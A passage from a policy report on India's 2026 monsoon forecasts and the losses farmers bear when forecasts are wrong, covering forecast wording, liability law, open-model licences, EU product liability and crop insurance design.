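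Selling livestock also differs from waiting to sow because each farmer's sale affects the price that others get. Suppose a cow is worth $600 today and, after allowing for feed, will be worth $300 if there is a drought or $900 if the rain is good. Selling is better if the chance of drought is above 50%. If a headline then sends so many farmers to market that today's price drops to $450, selling is better only above 75%. At a 60% chance of drought, a farmer should sell on the first day but keep the cow a week later, although the forecast hasn't changed. Aitken and colleagues assume in their analysis that one farmer's decision doesn't affect another's income, which isn't true here.

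### The date for Kerala, 2026

On 15 May 2026 the India Meteorological Department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, with a model error of four days either way. It later revised the forecast to between 28 May and 3 June. The monsoon arrived on 4 June, according to the Department's *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala* (2026), nine days after the first date and one day after the end of the revised range. The 26 May date came from the Department's long-standing statistical method, not from the separate AI block forecasts it launched the same month.

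The Deccan Chronicle editorial *Monsoon* (2026) called this the Department's second failure since it began forecasting the date 21 years earlier. On that record, the four-day margin had held about nine times out of ten. If the errors followed a bell curve, a nine-day error would then happen less than once in a thousand years. Large errors are evidently more common than that, and "± 4 days" doesn't show farmers how far off the date can be when the error exceeds four days.

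In 2026 the historical average would have been a better guide. The monsoon normally reaches Kerala on 1 June, with a standard deviation of about a week, and that year it arrived on 4 June, only three days late. Sharma (2026), in *Timely Onset Of Monsoon Over Kerala*, written for the private forecaster Skymet, called the onset timely for that reason.

The editorial also argued that the delay made a dry season more likely, and noted that the Department's earlier miss, in 2015, came in a drought year. Sharma writes that the onset date has no direct correlation with the monsoon's later progress or with the season's total rain. Two seasons are too few to show whether a late onset predicts a dry season, but a farmer who cut back because the rains reached Kerala late would have been relying on a weak signal.

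The miss in Kerala probably caused little direct loss elsewhere, because the onset date there is almost unrelated to local onset in the rest of India. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) argue in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* that if a forecast for a whole coastline can be wrong by nine days, the error for a single field can be larger. About half of India's cultivated land depends on rain alone, and such an error can force farmers there to buy seed twice.

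### The rest of the 2026 season

The India Meteorological Department's other forecasts for 2026 did better, though not in every region. The Department makes its monthly and seasonal forecasts by combining several physics-based global climate models. Its *Updated Long Range Forecast for the Southwest Monsoon Seasonal Rainfall* (2026), issued on 29 May, put the June–September total at 90% of the long-period average for 1971–2020, with a model error of four percentage points either way. It also gave a 60% chance of a "deficient" season, below 90% of that average, compared with 16% in the historical record.

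The table compares the Department's forecasts with the outcomes it reported, which Vikaspedia's *South West Monsoon updates* reproduces. Rainfall is shown as a percentage of the long-period average, and the August–September outcome is calculated from the monthly figures.

| Forecast | Most likely outcome, with its chance if given | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole season, all India | 90% ± 4; 84% chance of below normal or less | 87% |
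| June, all India | Below 92% | 65% |
| July, all India | Below 94% | 101% |
| August–September, all India | Below 94% | 87% |
| Season, Northwest | Below 92% (46% chance) | 94% |
| Season, Central | Below 94% (43% chance) | 97% |
| Season, South Peninsula | Below 94% (45% chance) | 76% |
| Season, Northeast | 94–106% (35% chance) | 74% |

India had its weakest monsoon in more than a decade, according to Business Standard's *El Nino impact* (2026), and the seasonal forecast was right. The India Meteorological Department had expected a dry July, but the month was slightly wetter than normal. Anyone judging the El Niño warnings at the end of July could easily have called them a false alarm, even though June and July together were about 12% below normal. The Department's *Outlook for the Rainfall during Second Half of the SW Monsoon Season* (2026), issued on 31 July, again forecast less rain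 than normal, and August and September were dry.

In three of the four regions, the category that the Department called most likely did not happen. This isn't strong evidence against the forecasts. The probabilities it gave to the most likely category in each region add up to 1.69, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts would be right in fewer than two regions on average. If the regions were independent, such forecasts would be right in one region or none about 44% of the time.

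The wording is a bigger problem than the probabilities. The Department described a below-normal season for the whole country as "most likely" when the chance was 84%, and used the same words for a normal season in the Northeast, where the chance was 35%. It put the chance of a below-normal season in the Northeast at 33% and an above-normal one at 32%, so the forecast was almost exactly what the historical record alone would give. An official in Assam who read only the summary would have thought that the models pointed to a normal season, when they showed no signal. East and Northeast India then had its driest monsoon since 1901.

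The Department gave the most likely category for the country's rainfall in July, and again in August and September, but not its probability. Readers couldn't tell whether "most likely" meant a chance closer to 35% or to 84%.

### What officials and farmers did in India

India's agriculture ministry prepared for drought by rushing to update decade-old contingency plans for 150–200 high-risk districts, covering crops, irrigation and imports (Shagun, 2026, *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact*). By mid-July, at least 65 of the 111 districts the government had given high priority were short of rain (Shagun, 2026, *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable*). That suggests the preparation was worthwhile, although the figure needs comparing with the share of other districts that were short of rain.

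A contingency plan costs little if the rains are good, so a ministry can sensibly prepare one even when drought is unlikely. A farmer who plants less land loses much more from a false alarm. In mid-July, Sivananda Damodara Pai, who heads the Department's regional centre in Chennai, said in The Week's *‘El Niño poses biggest threat to central India’* (2026) that central India was particularly at risk because it depends on rain-fed farming. Suggested responses included fast-maturing and drought-resistant varieties, mulching, drip irrigation and possibly sowing a smaller area.

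Central India then received 97% of its average rain. A farmer who had chosen a faster-maturing variety probably lost little, but one who had left land empty may have given up a crop. When the chance of a dry season is 43%, a measure that costs little in a normal season is often a better choice. Advice that lists cheap and expensive measures together but leaves out the 43% chance makes it hard for a farmer to choose between them.

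Even with a near-normal rainfall total across central India, seed rotted in dry ground in Khetia and seedlings scorched in Buldhana in July. In June, Maharashtra's government had expected better rain from 18 June in Vidarbha, the part of the state that includes Buldhana, according to The Pioneer's *Only 26% of rainfall in Maharashtra* (2026). Reports don't show whether the farmers relied on this. But a forecast of better rain doesn't mean the rain will last, and the Buldhana farmers lost their seedlings to a later dry spell.

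At the end of June, farmers across India had sown nearly 21% less land than a year earlier, and by mid-July the gap was 16%. June's rain was about a third below normal, so most who delayed sowing would probably have done so even without a forecast. These figures don't show how many farmers waited because of a warning and how many because their fields were dry.

No one appears to have published a national estimate of what farmers lost in 2026 by following a forecast. The evidence consists of local newspaper reports of losses among people with little money to spare. Farmers at Khetia told the Free Press Journal that, with their costs already high, they would struggle to afford seed and labour a second time.

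### Who acted first, and who paid

In Zimbabwe, Australia and India, a probability or a range became a simpler public message before many farmers made their decisions. In Zimbabwe, the press reported a 50% chance of poor rains as a catastrophe, and in Australia a shift in the odds became a declared event. In India, officials themselves reduced the percentages to "most likely". Publishing probabilities in a table meets a scientific standard but doesn't ensure that anyone outside the weather service will hear them.

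Better wording for farmers would not have prevented the credit problem in Zimbabwe, because the bank had already made its decision. AI forecasts could make such problems more common. If lenders use the block forecasts that India's Meteorological Department sends to the government's farm-records system, they could refuse or reprice loans block by block, perhaps before the farmers there receive a message. A calibrated forecast would not prevent this, since the bank in the worked example acts on a correct probability.

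Some cases support the idea that the poorest bear the losses better than others. It fits Zimbabwe best, where subsistence farmers lost access to credit and had few other ways to pay for seed. It is plausible in India, where a second sowing means new debt for many families. In the Yakima Valley, farmers could afford to drill wells and hire lawyers, and Australian farmers with enough money for feed could keep their animals while others sold. Savings probably affected who lost most in both places, but the cases contain no figures to show it.

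### Forecasts that nobody writes up

Case reports also distort how often forecasts fail. If a perfectly calibrated service gives a 60% chance of drought on 100 occasions, drought will follow on about 60 of them. On the other 40 or so, farmers will have sold animals or left land unplanted for nothing. If reporters write only about those failures, because farmers who saved their seed when drought did come have nothing dramatic to report, every published case will be a failure. Programme organisers choose successes instead, as they did with the farmers they quoted about India's 2025 messages.

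One remedy is to list every forecast when it is issued and score them all, as the table for India does for one season. In that table, the same forecaster was badly wrong about Kerala, right about the country's total, and close to uninformative about the Northeast. A longer list would show whether the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, which a collection of failures cannot show.

A list of forecasts still wouldn't show what farmers lost, because a wrong forecast that nobody acted on does no harm. Lenders already have part of the missing evidence. Their weekly records of loan applications and refusals in each district would show whether credit falls after a drought forecast, and how soon. Researchers could compare districts with similar weather but different forecasts, then ask the refused applicants what they planted.

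## Who bears the loss: law, licences and insurance

Suppose a farmer in Maharashtra gets a text message giving a 70% chance that the rains will start this week, sows after the first showers, and loses the seedlings in a dry spell. In the earlier worked example, that costs a dryland farmer 4,000 rupees an acre. The model's developer, the weather service, the ministry that sent the message, the bank that lent the money and the insurer could each, in principle, cover part of the loss, but the farmer usually bears nearly all of it.

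### When a government forecast is wrong

The clearest law on wrong forecasts is American, and the best-known case is *Brown v. United States* (1986), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the deaths of four fishermen. Two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, on 21 November 1980, after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. At 5 the next morning the service warned of 30–40 knot winds, but the boats were already in such winds and couldn't turn back. The wind later passed 70 knots.

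The government had known since September that a weather buoy near the fishing grounds sometimes gave erratic wind readings. It had stopped passing those readings to forecasters but had not fixed the fault. The trial judge found this negligent, accepted that good readings would have let the crews escape, and awarded damages to the families.

The appeals court reversed the award because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, has an exemption for officials' use of discretion, even when they abuse it. The court held that the government has discretion over how much to spend on forecasting, including on buoys. The judges also rejected the argument that the government owed the fishermen a duty of care because they relied on its forecasts. People rely on every public service, so that argument would leave nothing for the exemption to cover.

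The government can still be liable if it misleads people about a fact, as in an earlier case where the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark while an official list still advertised it. The fishermen, by contrast, complained about a prediction, and nobody had told them that the buoy's wind readings were in use. By this reasoning, an American farmer could not recover for a forecast that was too coarse or overconfident. A false message that the rains had already reached a district would be more like the lighthouse case. But Klein and Pielke (2002), in *Bad Weather?*, expect the exemption for discretion and another for misrepresentation to block most claims over federal forecasts.

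Later courts have followed *Brown*. The U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a 2001 ruling that protected the National Weather Service after it failed to warn of riptides. The Yakima farmers dropped their claim because of a similar immunity.

Pielke (2012) concludes that American scientists have very little reason to fear lawsuits over wrong forecasts, but notes that the law differs between countries. That protection comes from one US statute, so courts in India or Kenya could rule differently on a forecast that a ministry texts to farmers. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, although an appeal court later cleared the scientists. Pielke traces their legal exposure to the scientists' role in policy and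 politics. An official who tells farmers it is safe to sow may therefore run a greater legal risk than one who publishes a 30% chance of a dry spell.

### Private forecasters and model developers

Private companies don't have the government's immunity, but a farmer who has no contract with the company has little basis for a claim. Klein and Pielke describe *Brandt v. The Weather Channel*, a lawsuit over a man who drowned after a storm threw him from his boat. He had checked the channel first, and it had forecast no bad weather. The court held that a broadcaster owes no duty to its viewers, because such a duty would extend to anyone who relied on a forecast, including builders pouring concrete. A free text service for farmers is in much the same legal position as the channel.

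A paying customer has more protection. The forecaster must use reasonable care, which a court would judge by the methods that other meteorologists accept, so a customer can't win a case just by showing that a forecast was wrong. A service that sends farmers raw AI probabilities might fail this test, because they are known to be overconfident and the service can correct them. The legal scholar Marsha Baum describes a case in which a company was liable for not supplying the forecasts and warnings its contract promised. It is much easier to prove that a forecast was missing than that it was careless.

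A company can write a limit on its liability into the contract. According to Klein and Pielke, American courts are often hostile to such clauses when one side has much more bargaining power or the company was reckless. A smallholder who has to accept an app's terms to see tomorrow's rain forecast has almost no bargaining power.

The model's developer is further removed from the farmer. India's 2025 forecasts used AIFS, which ECMWF offers under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, and NeuralGCM, which Google offers under the share-alike version. Both licences exclude warranties and, as far as the law allows, the licensor's liability, even for negligence. These terms bind the model's user, which in India was the forecasting team. The farmer never agreed to them, so they don't by themselves rule out a claim. But the farmer would have to show that a developer who gave a model away owed a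 duty to someone who received only a text message based on it.

### Europe's new product liability law

Under product liability law, an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that a defective product caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) extends these rules to software placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems that run in the cloud. The directive doesn't help a farmer in Maharashtra who received a text message from a ministry, and even a farmer in Spain would find it hard to use.

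The preamble states that information is not a product. An app that calculates a sowing date is software, but a forecast sent by text message looks more like information, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial app is liable for its defects, while the original developer is not. A start-up that builds a paid sowing app on an open model could therefore be liable for the model's errors. An app can count as commercial even if it is free to its users, and so can a product supplied for a publicly funded service.

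The kinds of damage that the directive covers are the largest obstacle:

| Loss after following an app's advice | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Seedlings die on a farm that grows only for sale | No, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| Seedlings die on a plot that also feeds the family | Possibly, because it covers property with mixed use |
| The farmer waits because of a false warning and harvests less | No, because nothing was damaged and the loss is purely economic |
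| Seedlings die on land farmed by a company | No, because only natural persons can claim |

A farmer who grows partly for the household would still have to prove that the app was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A calibrated 30% forecast is not defective just because the dry spell came. An app that showed 30% when dry spells came 60% of the time might be defective, but the evidence would be in hundreds of past forecasts that the company holds. The directive makes companies disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. It also lets a court presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

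A company can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence has become weaker for forecast errors in unprecedented weather, because researchers have published experiments in which AI models failed on storms stronger than those in their training data. Contract terms can't exclude liability under the directive, so a "use at your own risk" clause would not protect the company.

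The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who supply and use AI systems but does not provide compensation for lost crops. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not weather forecasting or crop advice. A bank that used AI and local forecasts to score farmers for loans could face stricter rules than the supplier of an app that advised them when to sow.

### How an index can miss a failed field

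Insurance doesn't depend on whose fault the loss was, so it is the more promising source of payment for most farmers. India has two national schemes, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The larger, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), bases payments on yields, and the other bases them on a weather index. The weather scheme covers the crop loss that bad weather is expected to cause, according to the *Revised Operational Guidelines of PMFBY*.

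Index insurance pays according to a measurement that stands in for the loss, such as rainfall at a gauge. This is cheaper than inspecting every field, and claims are settled faster. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that a field fails but the index doesn't trigger a payment, or that it triggers one when the field is fine.

PMFBY's main cover also has basis risk, because insurers compare the average yield of a whole area with a threshold. The Ministry of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY) Operational Guidelines 2023* (2023) sets the threshold by averaging the best five of the past seven years and multiplying by 70, 80 or 90%. Every insured farmer growing the crop in the area then receives the same share of the sum insured:

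share paid = (threshold yield − actual yield) ÷ threshold yield

In the ministry's example, the best five wheat harvests average 3,760 kg a hectare, so the 80% threshold is 3,008 kg. If the area averages 2,700 kg a hectare, each farmer gets about 10% of the sum insured, whatever their own harvest. If it averages 3,100 kg, nobody is paid.

The heads of two insurance companies acknowledged to Rural Voice's *Fasal Bima* that a farmer can lose heavily and receive little or nothing because the area as a whole did better. Dinesh Wagh, who lost his pigeon pea crop in Solapur district to a heatwave in 2024, received 6,670 rupees for a crop he said would have earned 70,000–80,000. He and his neighbours had heard that insurers paid heat claims only above 45°C, a temperature Solapur rarely reaches. He then left his bananas uninsured, and a storm flattened nearly half of them.

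Basis risk can therefore leave farmers with a small payment and then lead them to give up their cover. Pudhari reported that the number of insured farmers in Nashik district fell by a third in 2026, from 247,792 to 164,918, despite the El Niño warnings and a premium of 60 rupees.

### Cover for a failed sowing

The Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), an official summary, lists "prevented sowing" among the risks that PMFBY covers nationwide, but under the ministry's guidelines each state decides whether to include this cover. It pays only if sowing or germination fails on more than 75% of an insurance unit's normal area for the crop, and the state must declare the failure within 30 days of the start of the sowing period.

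The payment is 25% of the sum insured. For groundnut insured at 20,000 rupees a hectare, that is 5,000 rupees a hectare, or about 2,000 an acre, which is half of what the dryland farmer loses in the worked example. The insurance on that crop then ends for everyone in the unit, including farmers whose seedlings survived. Farmers can insure a shorter-duration replacement crop if they enrol in time, but the guidelines allow no new enrolment for the crop that failed, so a farmer who sows soybean again after it fails has no insurance on it.

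The scheme has no separate payment for resowing. If fewer than three-quarters of the fields fail, the farmer has only the main cover, which is based on the harvest and does not include the cost of buying seed again. This suits a drought that stops nearly everyone from sowing better than a false onset, which mainly hurts those who sowed early. If 60% of an area's fields lose their seedlings after the first showers, while farmers on the other 40% wait and sow successfully, nobody is paid for the failed sowing. A good forecast can even cause this result. If it persuades farmers on more than a quarter of the land to wait, those who never received it lose their claim.

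The lender can also leave the farmer without cover. Banks deduct the premium from borrowers' accounts. If the state declares the failure after the bank has granted a loan but before it has deducted the premium, the farmer gets nothing and must still repay the loan.

Some states offer even less. Maharashtra revised its crop insurance rules in 2025 so that payments depend only on harvest yields, according to Down To Earth's *Climate mayhem in Marathwada* (2025). Rajan Kshirsagar, state president of the farmers' union All India Kisan Sabha, said the change removed cover for losses before and during sowing. If those rules still applied in 2026, the farmers in Buldhana whose seedlings scorched in July could not claim until the harvest. Telangana was unlikely to have any crop insurance in 2026, although an expert committee on El Niño had recommended it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Despite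 El Nino Panel Advice, No Crop Insurance This Year in State* (2026).

Governments sometimes pay relief instead. After the floods of 2025, Maharashtra promised farmers without irrigation 18,500 rupees a hectare, though the union said that only 10,000 of that was going to them directly. Such relief depends on a political decision after a disaster, so a farmer can't count on it when deciding whether to sow.

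### Insurance after the forecast is out

According to the newspaper, one reason for the delay in Telangana was that premiums would be "sky high" in an El Niño season. Insurance is expensive once everyone knows that a bad year is likely, so forecasts can make it harder to sell, especially since enrolment in PMFBY became voluntary in 2020. Down To Earth's *When crop insurance fails farmers* describes a scheme that already attracts mainly farmers whose land is at risk.

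Suppose a crop insured for 20,000 rupees fails completely one year in ten, so a premium of 2,000 covers the average claim. Now suppose a forecast puts the chance of failure at 25% in a quarter of years and 5% in the rest. If farmers enrol only in the risky years, the average claim rises to 5,000. Farmers pay a fixed 2% of the sum insured for most summer crops, or 400 rupees here, so the government would pay most of the increase. Closing enrolment before the forecast goes out would prevent this, as would selling cover for several years at a time.

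Insurance also changes how farmers use a forecast. If a scheme repaid half of the dryland farmer's 4,000-rupee loss, waiting would become worthwhile only when the chance of a false onset reached 50%, rather than 25%. At 30%, the farmer would sow. The average loss would be 1,200 rupees an acre, with the scheme paying 600, although waiting would have cost 1,000 in total. Full cover for resowing would give farmers no reason to heed a warning. Partial cover would still help a family that can't absorb a bad year, and it would let farmers take good risks, as some did in Telangana when insurance led them to plant more land.

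### Funding that pays before the loss

Humanitarian agencies, including the Red Cross and Red Crescent, have developed a way to release aid money based on a forecast. A funder and a local agency agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a set of actions and a budget. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the money is released without a further decision, and people get cash, seed or animal feed before the drought or flood arrives. If the disaster doesn't come, the funder accepts the cost of having acted in vain as part of the design.

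A fund can use calibrated probabilities to estimate the cost of false alarms. Suppose it gives farmers 1,000 rupees an acre for replacement seed when a false onset is likely. If it pays in seasons when the forecast probability averages 70%, no false onset follows three times in ten, and the fund spends about 1,430 rupees for every 1,000 that arrives before a false onset. A lower threshold that selects seasons averaging 40% raises this to 2,500 rupees but reaches more of the farmers who will need help. If the forecasts are overconfident and the true rate at the first threshold is 50% rather than 70%, the fund spends 2,000 rupees and may run out of money sooner than planned.

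The funder pays for false alarms, but farmers still bear the losses from misses, because they receive no money when the forecast does not cross the threshold. A fund like this therefore works best alongside insurance that pays out based on actual rainfall.

### Moving the loss without silencing the forecaster

Holding forecasters liable for wrong forecasts could make forecasts worse by giving forecasters a reason to say less, though it might seem fairer than leaving the loss with farmers. In *Brown*, the First Circuit worried that an agency with money for only one marker buoy might place none if it risked heavy damages for not placing three. Klein and Pielke mention reports that Brazilian authorities considered charging a television forecaster with raising a false alarm after a prediction of heavy rain on New Year's Eve proved wrong.

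These arguments and anecdotes don't measure how liability affects forecasts. Clients have always been able to sue American private forecasters, yet the forecasters' revenue grew from an estimated $200 million in 1990 to $500 million in 1999. However, lawyers considered the threat of lawsuits remote, so this growth doesn't show what would happen if claims were common.

How a rule defines a wrong forecast matters more than whether there is a penalty. Suppose a ministry had to compensate farmers whenever a false onset followed a forecast that put its chance below 50%. A forecaster who believed the chance was 30% could protect the ministry from claims by announcing 50%. The dryland farmer would wait at either figure, but the irrigated farmer might now wait too, although sowing would cost less on average. A guarantee on dates would have a similar effect, because it would encourage forecasters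 to give ranges such as "between 1 June and 15 July", which are almost never wrong but almost always too wide to be useful.

A compensation fund could avoid this by separating what the service pays from what the farmer receives. The service's contribution could rise with its Brier score over the season. If the true chance is 30%, forecasting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and forecasting 50% gives 0.25, so a service that exaggerated would expect to pay more. A service that issued no forecast would have to pay as if it had forecast the historical frequency, because otherwise it could avoid paying by not forecasting. Farmers' payments would depend on the rain at the nearest gauge, not on the forecast, so farmers would still face basis risk. The incentive to forecast honestly would be weaker for a ministry than for a company, because a ministry would pay with public money.

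The EU directive lets countries compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, where nobody can be held liable for damage from a defective product. A simpler step in India would be for PMFBY to offer optional resowing cover, triggered by a measured dry spell after onset. PMFBY recently added similar cover for damage by wild animals, which states can choose to include, according to Agri Times' *PMFBY clarifies crop loss criteria, expands cover for wild animal damage*.

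Published accuracy records cost much less than any of these, though they don't replace lost seed. Klein and Pielke recommend that companies evaluate their forecasts rigorously, partly because the results would help defend a lawsuit and show customers how far to trust the product. They also warn that inflated claims of accuracy increase a company's legal exposure. A farm service that published every forecast beside the rain that followed would therefore have some legal protection and a reason not to oversell.

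The fishermen's families also argued that the government should have announced that it had stopped using the buoy's wind readings. The judges replied that publishing such details was at the government's discretion, and that a duty to publish them would open its methods to scrutiny by the courts. A farm service could publish them voluntarily, for example by telling farmers when it has changed its model or lost data from the rain gauges in their district.
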